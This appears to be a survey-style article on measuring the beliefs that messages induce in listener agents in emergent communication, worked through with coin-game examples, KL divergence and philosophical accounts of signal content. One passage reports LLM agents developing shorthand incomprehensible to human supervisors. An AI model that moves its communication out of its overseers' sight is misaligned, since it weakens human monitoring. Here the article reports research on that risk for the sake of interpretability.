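# Measuring the beliefs that messages induce in listeners in emergent communication

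## Communication games and the listener's belief

Emergent communication is the signalling system that artificial agents develop when they start without a language and train together on a task. The agents can send each other symbols or vectors (lists of numbers) that have no meaning assigned beforehand. Research on it began with computer simulations of how human language might have evolved. The survey *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) dates the first work with deep neural networks as agents to 2016.

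After training, the agents often do their task well, but a person who reads their messages may have no idea what the messages mean. One way to find out is to examine how a message changes the listener's beliefs about the world. To do that, we need to know the structure of the game in which the agents learned and define "belief" in a way that can apply to a neural network.

### How a game runs

Communication is useful only if the agents know different things. In a small invented game, a coin lies in one of two boxes, left or right, and its position is the hidden state. One agent, the speaker, sees the coin and sends one of two symbols, A or B, which have no meaning when training begins. The other agent, the listener, cannot see the coin but sees a lamp that the speaker cannot see. In some rounds the lamp stays dark, and the coin is equally likely to be in either box. In other rounds the lamp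 shines over one box, and the coin is in that box three times out of four. The listener's context is what it already observes when the message arrives. After receiving the message, the listener opens one box. Both agents score a point if the coin is inside, and neither does otherwise.

Because the speaker and listener share the reward, training favours a speaker whose symbols depend on the coin and a listener who acts on them. The rules don't favour A for "left" over A for "right", so two pairs that train separately can settle on opposite codes. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) describes this kind of failure in real systems, where agents that had trained separately could not interpret each other's protocols.

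Most experiments use the reference game, a larger relative of the coin game that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on signalling. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, run a typical one. The speaker receives a target image and produces a message, which the listener uses to pick an image from a set of candidates that includes the target. Both agents receive a reward that depends on whether the pick was right. The hidden state is the identity of the target. Across studies, the number of wrong candidates ranges from none (the listener then says whether the one image it sees is the target) to thousands. In a close variant, the reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message.

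In a navigation game, the agents move as well as communicate. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) uses two cars that must cross an intersection without colliding, although neither can see the other. At every step, each car observes its own situation, receives the message the other car sent one step earlier, moves, and sends a new message. Each car is therefore both speaker and listener, and the hidden state for one car is the other's situation. The cars could cross safely using several different codes, such as reporting their exact coordinates at every step or signalling only when they enter and leave the intersection.

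### How the agents learn their messages

The networks start with random weights, so their messages are noise. The simplest way to train the networks is reinforcement learning, in which the only teaching signal is the reward. A common rule, REINFORCE, makes the choices in a rewarded round more probable. Suppose that in the coin game the coin is on the left, the speaker happens to send A, and the listener happens to open the left box. Both choices then become slightly more likely. Over thousands of rounds, this accidental pairing can become a convention.

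Reward is a limited training signal, though, because it does not show the speaker how another symbol would have done. Neural networks learn from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each internal number would change the final error. If the message is a continuous vector, the speaker gets a richer signal, because the gradient can be calculated from the listener's action back through the message into the speaker. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, take the DIAL system of Foerster and colleagues (2016) as their example and observe that such a channel in effect joins the two agents into one large network. In RIAL, the discrete counterpart from the same 2016 work, the agents send discrete symbols, so no gradient passes between them and each agent treats the other as part of its environment.

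The straight-through Gumbel-softmax trick is a compromise in which the speaker sends a discrete symbol, but training uses a smooth approximation of the choice so that a gradient can pass through it. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 use only this trick and 11 use only REINFORCE.

The form of a message affects how easily a person can interpret it. A vector message is part of a network's internal state, and its individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would name. Andreas and colleagues call such messages "neuralese". Discrete symbols seem easier to interpret because analysts can at least count them and tabulate when they occur, and researchers adopted them partly because they wanted readable protocols. Tabulation sometimes helps show what symbols mean. Lazaridou and Baroni cite a system whose string for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 was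 associated with food in general and 2250 with baked food. But analysts usually do not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

### Belief as a probability distribution

In this setting, a listener's belief is a probability distribution over hidden states. The prior is the belief before the message arrives, which already takes the context into account, and the posterior is the belief afterward. Anyone who knows the speaker policy, which is the probability that the speaker sends each message in each state, can use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior from the prior.

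Suppose that training has left the coin game's speaker with a sloppy policy. It sends A in 90 per cent of rounds when the coin is on the left, but also in 30 per cent of rounds when the coin is on the right. The lamp is dark, so the prior is 0.5 for each box, and the symbol A arrives. For each state, multiply the prior by the probability of A in that state, then divide by the total:

P(left | A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

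Message A has raised the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.75. If the lamp shines over the right box, the prior for "left" is only 0.25, and the same message gives 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.225) = 0.5. If the lamp shines over the left box, the probability after the message is 0.9. The belief that A induces therefore depends on what the listener already believed, so anyone measuring induced belief has to state the context.

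To compare two beliefs we need a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over states s it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) · log [P(s) / Q(s)]

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Let P be the posterior just calculated with the lamp dark (0.75 left, 0.25 right), and let Q be the belief of a listener who ignores the message and stays at 0.5 for each box. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.75 × log(1.5) + 0.25 × log(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.21 bits, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence also grows steeply when an outcome with substantial probability under P is nearly impossible under Q. For a listener who jumps to 0.99 for "left", the divergence from the same posterior is 0.86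 bits, much larger than for the listener who ignored the message.

### The ideal listener and the actual one

The figure of 0.75 describes the ideal-listener belief, which is the belief of a listener who knows the speaker's policy exactly and applies Bayes' rule without error. We calculated it from the prior and the speaker's policy, without using the listener's network. The actual listener belief is the distribution that best describes what the trained listener represents, reports or acts on. The two may agree, but whether they do is an empirical question that studying the speaker alone cannot answer.

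Measuring the actual belief is difficult because most trained listeners do not store one explicitly. In the driving game of Andreas and colleagues, for example, each agent's network takes in an observation, its own memory vector and the other car's message at each step. It outputs an estimate of future reward for every possible action, a new memory vector and a new message. None of these outputs is a distribution over the other car's positions. Andreas and colleagues still define the meaning of a message by the Bayesian posterior, while granting that neither people nor trained agents generally compute it explicitly. They cite earlier findings that people and suitably trained networks can be modelled as Bayesian reasoners. The ideal listener is therefore a reasonable first guess about a well-trained agent, but it needs to be checked for any particular agent.

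Some listeners come closer to stating an explicit belief. In the reference game of Vanderplaetse and colleagues, the listener scores every candidate image against the message and converts the scores into probabilities, which form a distribution over hidden states. But the listener then picks the candidate with the highest probability, so a good success rate does not establish that the other probabilities are accurate.

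Researchers need a measurable definition of "belief" before they can test claims about it. A listener's belief might be what a second model can decode from its internal activity, what it answers when asked, or the distribution that would explain its choices. These definitions can give different results for the same network, so researchers have to specify which one they mean.

### Why a high score is not enough

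In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that the vast majority of recent papers measured communication by showing that agents earned more reward once they had a channel. Lowe and colleagues accept this as a sign that the agents make some use of the channel, but call it a coarse measure. It works tolerably well in a reference game, because the agents can only send messages and respond to them. When agents also move about and affect the world, one system may outscore another because its agents act better, even if they communicate no better.

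The coin game has a further problem, which no improvement in scorekeeping would remove. Here are three listeners who have just received A with the lamp dark:

| Listener | Belief in "left" | KL divergence from the ideal belief | Box opened | Chance of a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.75 | 0 bits | Left | 75% |
| Barely moved | 0.55 | 0.12 bits | Left | 75% |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.86 bits | Left | 75% |

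The three listeners score the same, but their different beliefs would lead to different choices if the game changed. If each were offered a guaranteed 0.8 of a point for leaving both boxes shut, the overconfident listener would still open the left box, while the other two would take the offer.

Agents can also score well using messages that are not about what they seem to be about. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), who trained two agents on a reference game with pairs of photographs from about 500 categories of object. The agents did nearly as well when the experimenters replaced the photographs with blobs of random noise, so their symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties. It would have been wrong to infer from the agents' success that they had invented words for things like dogs and cars. Success in a reference game shows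 only that some useful information reached the listener. In games where the agents have more to do, even that is uncertain, because a message can vary with what the speaker sees (positive signalling) without changing what the listener does (which would be positive listening).

A wrong interpretation of a message causes practical problems for people who supervise such agents or work beside them. Lowe and colleagues list fault detection, performance assessment and trust among the reasons to understand agents' messages. If a human driver joined the two cars at the intersection, it would matter a good deal whether a given message leads the listening car to expect the other car to be already in the junction or only near it. The record of past crossings may not be enough to tell which.

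A partial remedy is to have the agents communicate in English, which *large language models* (LLMs), networks trained on huge amounts of human text, can do. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) counts it as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read LLM agents' messages without decoding them. But *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which LLM agents exchange internal vectors instead of words, and agents that start out using English don't always continue to use it.

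In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents treat a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the list of remedies. The agents were limited to 2,000 characters per round in some runs and 150 in others, and in some runs they could also discuss their performance between rounds. With the 150-character limit and discussion, the strongest models abandoned ordinary English. The average perplexity of their messages (how surprising the text is to a model of English) was 1,700, compared with 320 in runs with the 2,000-character limit and no discussion. Perplexity measures only distance from English, so a terse human shorthand would probably score high too, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also describe the resulting languages as incomprehensible to people.

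There is still little research on the listener's side. Chen and colleagues note that the beliefs guiding communication in trained agents remain latent, and that formal methods for analysing how messages affect decisions are underdeveloped. Vanderplaetse and colleagues say that the interpretation of emergent messages has not yet been studied extensively. Bailey and colleagues report that most of the interesting recent results come from models with fewer than six million parameters, usually in simple environments. *GlossoGen* reports a somewhat encouraging result for larger models. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of a team with a newcomer, the newcomer could learn the team's language from past messages and the accompanying actions, without seeing the discussions in which the team had agreed on its terms.

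## Reference, belief and action as accounts of what a message means

Someone who has watched many rounds of the coin game could say that the symbol A stands for "left", that it makes an undecided listener 75 per cent sure that the coin is on the left, or that it gets the listener to open the left box. Each explanation belongs to a general account of what messages mean.

On the reference account, the meaning of a message is its referent (an object, a property or a state), and the semantics of a language is a function that assigns a referent to every message. Vanderplaetse and colleagues define the semantics of an emergent language roughly this way. On the belief account, the meaning of a message m in context c is the distribution over hidden states that it induces, P(s | m, c). On the action account, it is the distribution over the listener's actions that the message induces, P(a | m, c).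 Andreas and colleagues call the belief account "semantic" and the action account "pragmatic".

The three accounts of A largely agree when the lamp is dark, but they differ when it shines over the left box. An ideal listener would then open the left box even without a message, so A makes the listener more confident without changing what it does.

### The case for each account

Interpreting messages by reference produces a dictionary, which is what people usually want from an interpretation. If symbols keep their referents wherever they occur, a person who has learned a few dozen of them can read messages that no agent has sent before. Birch notes in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that researchers also routinely describe animal alarm calls as referential, such as the different calls vervet monkeys give for eagles, leopards and snakes. Reference also allows for mistakes. Vervets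 sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah, which is an error if the call refers to leopards.

The action account starts from what an observer can record. A listener's network may contain nothing that deserves to be called a belief, but every listener acts, and training rewards it for its actions. Information theory explains how a receiving system reproduces a difference that existed in a sending system. Reich (2022) argues in *A theory of interaction semantics* that this process transports no meaning, so meaning has to come from what the receiving system does with a character it receives. On this view, two characters mean the same thing if processing them leads to equivalent states of the world, which explains why two pairs of agents can use A and B in opposite ways and still communicate equally well. The action account also applies to commands as naturally as to reports.

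The main advantage of the belief account is that it is general enough to predict what a listener would do if the rewards changed. If a listener always picks the action with the highest expected reward, the belief and the rewards on offer determine the action, apart from ties. The action rarely determines the belief. For example, three listeners with very different beliefs all opened the left box. The disadvantage of the belief account is that nobody can observe a belief directly.

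### Mapping messages to referents

Most attempts to read emergent messages start from reference. The simplest method is to count which messages occur with which inputs. Here are the expected counts for 1,000 rounds of the coin game, with the sloppy speaker and the coin on each side half the time:

| Symbol | Coin on the left | Coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 150 |
| B | 50 | 350 |

An analyst would probably write down "A = left, B = right". Lowe and colleagues found that when a game has too many states for a full table, papers show some messages and inputs that often occur together.

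Context independence turns this kind of reading into a score. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced it to measure whether symbols keep their meaning from one context to another. In their game, a listener moves around a small grid to collect, paint or deliver coloured blocks, and a speaker who knows the goal sends one message at the start. The researchers choose a set C of concepts, such as "red", "two" and "paint". From recorded games they estimate P(c | v), the probability of concept c given symbol v, and P(v | c), the probability of the symbol given the concept. For each concept c, let v_c be the symbol with the highest P(c | v). Then

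CI = (1/|C|) Σ P(v_c | c) · P(c | v_c)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The score is 1 when every concept has its own symbol and that symbol serves no other concept. In the coin game, the best symbol for "left" is A, which contributes 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The best symbol for "right" is B, which contributes 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.61. The average is 0.64.

Simple counts are enough there because each message has one symbol and each state involves one concept. For longer messages, Bogin and colleagues use IBM model 1, an early machine-translation method that estimates which words in two languages correspond. One of their languages, for five colours and three quantities, scored 0.74. Symbol 7 matched "yellow" perfectly in that language. Symbol 8 always referred to blue, but the usual message for three blue blocks was just symbol 9.

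Messages can be informative and still score low on context independence. Bogin and colleagues also tested an artificial speaker that gave every task its own fixed, random string of symbols. Listeners trained with this speaker completed nearly every collecting task, even with eight colours and three quantities. But the code scored only 0.09 to 0.17, because its strings had no reusable parts. On the belief account, each string is as informative as a message can be, since it leaves only one possible task.

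Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD), which Vanderplaetse and colleagues published in January 2026, searches for patterns in whole messages. The researchers first describe each image by its attributes, such as the shapes in it, and by "hyperattributes", such as whether both shapes are filled. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sorts the speaker's messages into groups according to the value of one attribute or hyperattribute.
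2. Within each group, it finds the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, it records the combination of symbols.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, because they distinguish nothing.

The output is a list of patterns, each paired with its attribute values. Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied the algorithm to two sets of images, one of which showed pairs of simple shapes in different arrangements. In one language for these images, seven of the ten positions in the messages never changed. The other three carried some information about the shapes, but no pattern indicated how the shapes were arranged. Listeners who used this language picked the right image only about 24 per cent of the time.

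The other set contained cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects. The listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, and ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules for each speaker. In at least one of these languages, a whole string of symbols corresponded to a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding", and Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that ASRD may have difficulty finding meaningful patterns in such languages. The more successful agents were therefore harder to interpret, although the two sets also differed in how easily their images could be told apart.

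### What a dictionary leaves out

All these methods describe the speaker. Lowe and colleagues class context independence as a measure of positive signalling, and say that displays of co-occurrence usually test only positive signalling too. ASRD belongs in the same group because it analyses messages and images without using the listener's responses. Maps from messages to referents also lose some of the information a listener could learn from a message.

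Some messages exclude options without naming any single one. In the shape language, a 10 in all three variable positions indicated that both shapes were filled and that they differed, but not which was the square and which the circle. ASRD could detect this because the researchers had defined a hyperattribute for "both filled". They had defined none for "anything except two crosses", so a symbol with that use would have matched nothing on their list. The belief account doesn't require defining such categories in advance, because an excluded state is a state with probability zero.

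Other messages leave the listener uncertain. Before running ASRD on the shape messages, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a speaker's messages for a given combination of attributes. With the same filter, ASRD would pair A with "left" in the coin game and find no rule for "right". Reducing the original table to this dictionary leaves out the 150 rounds in which the speaker sent A and the coin was on the right. In the full table, the coin was on the left in 450 of the 600 rounds with A, which gives the ideal listener's probability of 0.75.

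The effect of a message can also depend on context. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) compares the listener's actual accuracy with that of a hypothetical listener who chooses, from the objects present, the one that most often goes with the signal. If the actual listener does better, it must be combining the signal with the context in a more complex way. The paper predicts that a language that depends more on context will look more "imperfect" to an observer who considers only the signals.

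Context mattered even more in the experiment with photographs and random noise, which Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) report in *How agents see things*. They trained agents on two versions of the game. In one, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have encouraged the agents to communicate about kinds.

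Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of photographs was inside each network and correlated these similarities across networks. In the game with shared photographs, the correlation between successful speakers and listeners was 0.98, but their correlation with the input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects, was only 0.33. Two avocados that were similar in the input became dissimilar in the speaker, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became almost identical.

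This helps explain the agents' success with random noise. Agents from the shared-photograph game chose the right image 95 per cent of the time and those from the other game 87 per cent, when guessing would give 50. When the experimenters kept the same two noise images but swapped which one was the target, the speaker's most probable symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs. This is further evidence that the speaker used symbols to compare the two images and not to name objects.

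The belief account works better for these symbols, but it requires choosing which hidden states the beliefs are about. For example, a symbol can give the listener an accurate belief about which of two images is the target while telling it little about what kind of object the target is. The experiment also has a limitation that *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) identifies in most work of this type. The agents receive images through a fixed, pre-trained network, so the results concern how language relates to that input, not how language and visual perception shape each other.

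### When belief and action disagree

Belief and action can require different translations of the same word, as an example from Andreas and colleagues shows. One language has a name for each of three shapes. Another has only the words "few" and "many", for shapes with few sides and shapes with many. A speaker knows which shape is the target, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely, and a translator must translate "hexagon" for a listener who knows only the two-word language.

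| Word | Belief: triangle | Belief: hexagon | Belief: octagon | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | Large |
| "many" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | Large |

A translator who follows the belief account should translate "hexagon" as "many". The KL divergence from the belief that "hexagon" induces to the belief that "many" induces is 1 bit. For "few" it is infinite, because the belief that "few" induces gives the hexagon zero probability. A translator who follows the action account should choose "few", because only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, even though it leaves the listener certain that the shape is a triangle. Andreas and colleagues say that such a translator might have to "lie".

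If the agents will only ever pull this lever, "few" is the better translation, since "many" leaves the listener with an even chance of being right. But Andreas and colleagues want people to form true beliefs about the systems they use, so they choose the belief account. This account has the advantage if the task changes and the listener must fetch a lid that fits the shape. After "few" it would always bring the triangular lid, whereas after "many" it would bring the right one half the time.

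"Many" would also be the choice under a reference account that lets a word name a set of shapes, because the set includes the hexagon. This extended account is close to the belief account but has no probabilities.

### Lewis and Skyrms on the content of signals

Philosophers have examined this connection in detail, starting with David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to defend the idea that meaning can rest on convention, which the philosopher W. V. Quine had attacked. He began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant that the enemy was coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). The code works because the person hanging the lanterns and the people watching for them follow matching rules. If either side changed its rule alone, both would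 do worse. The opposite code would have worked just as well, which is why the choice between them is a convention.

Lewis's agents are rational and choose their conventions deliberately. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, which makes his models more like the training of artificial agents. He also described the content of a signal numerically. For each state, take the probability after the signal, divide it by the probability before, and take the logarithm. The list of results is the signal's informational content:

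I(m) = ⟨ log₂ [P(s₁ | m) / P(s₁)], log₂ [P(s₂ | m) / P(s₂)], … ⟩

Suppose a signal changes the probabilities of two states from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Its content is about +0.85 bits for the first state and −2.32 bits for the second. The average of these numbers, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.53 bits, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one.

Skyrms's vector describes a change in probabilities, while induced belief is the resulting distribution. Anyone who knows the prior can convert one into the other. When the lamp shines over the left box, A also leads to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the prior is 0.75 and 0.25, so its content is only +0.26 and −1.32 bits. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calculates a second vector from the probabilities of the listener's actions, which in effect puts the action account into the same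 notation.

Skyrms treats the probabilities as objective frequencies in a population. His vector therefore measures what a signal indicates given how speakers use it, which is closer to the ideal-listener belief than to any actual listener's belief.

He also derives a more familiar kind of content, propositional content, from the vector. A signal's propositional content is that the real state is one of those the signal does not rule out. If the vector for four states is ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩, the signal rules out states 3 and 4, so its propositional content is "state 1 or state 2".

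### Whether a signal can be false

Birch shows that on Skyrms's account no signal can have false propositional content, even though ordinary claims can be false. A signal rules out a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero. These probabilities are frequencies, so speakers must never send the signal in that state. But the signal would be false only if a speaker sent it in a state it rules out, so its content can never be false. If vervets sometimes give the leopard call for a cheetah, the call truthfully indicates "leopard or cheetah", and the monkey has made no error. Birch credits the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith with briefly noting the problem in 2013.

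The problem arises no matter how rare the errors are. If a speaker in the coin game sends A only when the coin is on the left, then with the lamp dark the content of A is ⟨+1, −∞⟩ and its claim is "left". If the speaker also sends A by mistake once in every million rounds with the coin on the right, the content becomes roughly ⟨+1, −19⟩. The listener should still be almost certain that the coin is on the left, but the claim becomes "left or right", which rules out neither position.

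Birch's solution is to define a signal's propositional content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, which is a stable code that uses different signals for different states. In the coin game, that code would presumably be A for left and B for right, so A would be false whenever the coin was on the right. Birch argues that this gives reasonable results in a well-known model of the evolution of communication, but he admits that it is difficult to apply to real signals. With trained agents, the training algorithm would have to take the place of evolution. Finding the nearest separating equilibrium is easy with two symbols but could be very hard with a large network.

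Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reply that a signal gets its content in situations where speaker and listener have common interests. That content can then be false when a speaker uses the signal in a situation where their interests conflict. This account works well for deception but is less helpful for the sloppy speaker, who makes mistakes even though both agents always want the same thing.

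In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue that informational content is not enough, and that theorists implicitly use a richer idea of content when they discuss these models, especially where false content matters. To make that idea precise, they define functional content, which depends on how far each state of the world helps to keep the signal in use. In the coin game, signal A stays in use because of the rounds in which the coin is on the left and both agents score. Its functional content would therefore concern "left", even though the speaker sometimes sends it for "right". The paper tests the definition on several cases, including deception and codes in which some states share a signal. Godfrey-Smith has since defended functional content against the proposals of Birch and of Skyrms and Barrett.

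Researchers who measure induced belief can leave much of this dispute open. If a listener is 75 per cent sure of "left" and the coin is on the right, its belief is inaccurate whether or not the message was false. An actual listener can also be wrong in a way that Skyrms's frequencies do not capture. Suppose a speaker sends A only for "left" during training, but later starts to send it for "right" as well. The informational content of A then changes, but a listener that has stopped learning remains certain of "left". The listener's belief alone does not determine what the message should have conveyed, so researchers need a separate way of deciding what the speaker meant.

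### Whether the listener understands the parts

Reference seems most useful when messages have parts, because each part can have its own dictionary entry. But the speaker may use the parts consistently without the listener understanding them separately. Freeborn illustrates this problem, which other philosophers had raised earlier, with two speakers who describe a professor's clothes. One sends "dress" or "suit" and the other sends "red" or "blue". The listener must identify which of four equally likely outfits the professor is wearing. After successful training, each pair of words gives the listener the 2 bits it needs.

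One speaker then replaces "red" with a new word, "rouge". A listener who understands "dress" should still know from "dress" and "rouge" that the professor is wearing a dress, and lose only the colour. Since half the outfits are red, the average loss should be half a bit per round. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard listener lost almost one bit. During training it had recorded which actions earned a reward for each pair of words, not for each word, so it had learned "red dress" as a single label and got no information about the outfit from "dress" with "rouge".

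Freeborn's simplest solution is a listener that keeps a separate record for each word. If the listener only added these records together, then after "red" and "dress" it would choose the red dress just half the time, and the red suit or the blue dress a quarter of the time each. It also needs a mathematical function that makes it favour the strongest option more heavily. With this function, the listener lost only about half a bit of information because of the new word. In a second solution, the listener keeps records for both single words and combinations.

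Before the change of word, a context-independence score would have been the same for both kinds of listener, because the speakers used the same code. The difference showed only in how the listeners responded to the unfamiliar word. Freeborn notes that the listener with separate records for each word is equivalent to a very simple neural network, so networks can learn to use parts in this way. A larger network could also memorise whole combinations, and perfect performance on familiar messages would not show which it had done.

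## Calculating the belief a message should induce

Calculating the ideal-listener belief takes a single application of Bayes' rule, as in the two-box coin game. But the result depends heavily on the speaker policy, which can be hard to establish for trained agents.

### The posterior formula

Let s be a state the speaker might be in, meaning whatever the speaker observes, and let c be the listener's context. The probability that the speaker is in state s and sends message m is the product of P(s | c), the probability of the state given the context, and P(m | s), the probability that a speaker in that state sends m. A listener who receives m can discard every case in which the speaker would have sent something else. Dividing by the total probability of the remaining cases gives

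P(s | m, c) = P(m | s) · P(s | c) / Σ P(m | s′) · P(s′ | c)

where the sum runs over every state s′ the speaker could be in. The prior, P(s | c), comes from the game, and the speaker policy, P(m | s), comes from the trained speaker. The denominator is the overall probability of receiving m in context c, and it makes the results add up to 1. Andreas and colleagues put the joint probability P(s, c) where this version has P(s | c). The result is the same, because the two differ only by the factor P(c), which cancels.

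The formula assumes that the speaker cannot see the listener's context. If the speaker can see it, the policy has to be P(m | s, c). In the two-box coin game, a speaker who saw the lamp might send A when the lamp was on the same side as the coin and B when it was on the other side. An analyst who pooled the rounds with the lamp on the left and on the right would find that A was sent equally often for each box, and would wrongly conclude that A carried no information.

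In a version of the coin game with a third box, the speaker still sends A or B, and the listener's context gives priors of 0.5 for left, 0.3 for middle and 0.2 for right.

| | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of sending A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Belief after A | 0.776 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 1 |

The probabilities in the second row need not add up to 1, because they describe the same message in three different states. A state gains probability if the speaker sends A there more often than it does overall (0.58), and loses probability if the speaker sends A there less often. The probability of "right" therefore falls slightly, even though the speaker sends A half the time when the coin is there. The KL divergence from the new belief to the prior is 0.492 − 0.131 − 0.037, or about 0.32 bits.

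Now suppose the lamp shines over the right box and changes the priors to 0.1 for left, 0.3 for middle and 0.6 for right. The speaker can't see the lamp, so it sends A with the same probabilities as before. The products are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.30, and the beliefs after A are 0.214, 0.071 and 0.714. This listener is therefore fairly sure of "right" after the same message that made the earlier listener fairly sure of "left".

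In both cases, A is 1.8 times as likely when the coin is on the left as when it is on the right (0.9 / 0.5), so it multiplies the odds of left against right by 1.8 in any context. The odds go from 2.5 to 4.5 in the first context and from about 0.17 to 0.3 in the second. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of how people understand alerts during a time-critical task, relies on the same property, since a listener whose prior strongly favours one referent can settle on it after a message that would leave another listener uncertain.

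### Averaging back to the prior

The posteriors have to pass a consistency test. Multiply the belief after each message by the probability of that message, and add up the results. For any state s,

Σ P(m | c) · P(s | m, c) = Σ P(m | s) · P(s | c) = P(s | c)

where both sums run over all messages. The first step follows from the posterior formula, and the second holds because the speaker always sends some message, so P(m | s) adds up to 1. If silence is an option, it counts as a message too.

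In the first context, the speaker sends A with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.42. The belief after B is 0.05 / 0.42, 0.27 / 0.42 and 0.10 / 0.42.

| | Probability | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.58 | 0.776 | 0.052 | 0.172 |
| After B | 0.42 | 0.119 | 0.643 | 0.238 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average equals the prior because a listener can't expect a message to make "left" more probable on average. If it did expect that, it should already have assigned "left" a higher probability.

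In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a set of beliefs Bayes plausible if their average, weighted by how often each belief is induced, equals the prior. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A "guilty" report then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and raises the judge's belief to 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction. The other report lowers the belief to 0. The average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

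Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction, meaning that every set of beliefs that averages to the prior results from some speaker policy. The test is therefore weak if an analyst takes the posteriors and the message probabilities from the same estimated policy, because even a badly wrong policy will pass.

Checking that the posteriors average to the prior is more useful when the message probabilities come from recorded games. Suppose an analyst estimates that the speaker sends A for "left" with probability 0.7, when the true figure is 0.9. The analyst's posteriors, weighted by the recorded message frequencies of 0.58 and 0.42, give "left" an average probability of 0.54. The prior is 0.5, so the mismatch reveals the error. The check misses errors that leave the overall frequency of A unchanged. Estimates of 0.78 for "left", 0.3 for "middle" and 0.5 for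 "right" would pass, because they also imply that the speaker sends A in 58 per cent of rounds.

Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, show that when a speaker sends private messages to several listeners, Bayes plausibility is necessary but not sufficient for a distribution of the listeners' beliefs to be inducible. For example, one listener can never be certain of state X while another is certain of state Y, because there must be at least one state that every listener considers possible. But one listener can be certain of X while another gives X only a tiny probability.

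### Estimating the speaker policy

The speaker policy is easy to obtain in a small game with discrete symbols. An analyst can run the speaker many times in each state and count its messages, or read the probabilities directly from its network. Andreas and colleagues took the learned agents' message probabilities from the agents' policy. They could not do this for the human players in their study, so they estimated P(m | s) by training a small neural network on records of human games to predict which word or phrase a person would use after a given observation.

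Vectors are harder to handle because the speaker may never send exactly the same one twice. The usual remedy is to replace the probability of a message with a probability density, which describes how concentrated messages are around each point. The density depends on how much noise the analyst assumes. Suppose a speaker's message is a single number, near 2 when the coin is on the left and near 3 when it is on the right, and the listener receives 2.2. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two boxes are equally likely, the posterior for "left" is 0.77. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is almost exactly 1. If the channel has no real noise, the ideal listener in the calculation may rely on differences between messages that are too small for any trained network to use.

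The denominator causes a different difficulty, because it requires a sum over all the states the speaker could be in. In a game with photographs or continuous positions, nobody can list them. Andreas and colleagues replace the sum with a sample:

1. They draw a pair of observations, one for the speaker and one for the listener, from the game.
2. They keep the listener's observation and draw alternative speaker observations that could have occurred with it.
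3. They calculate P(m | s) for the real observation and each alternative, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

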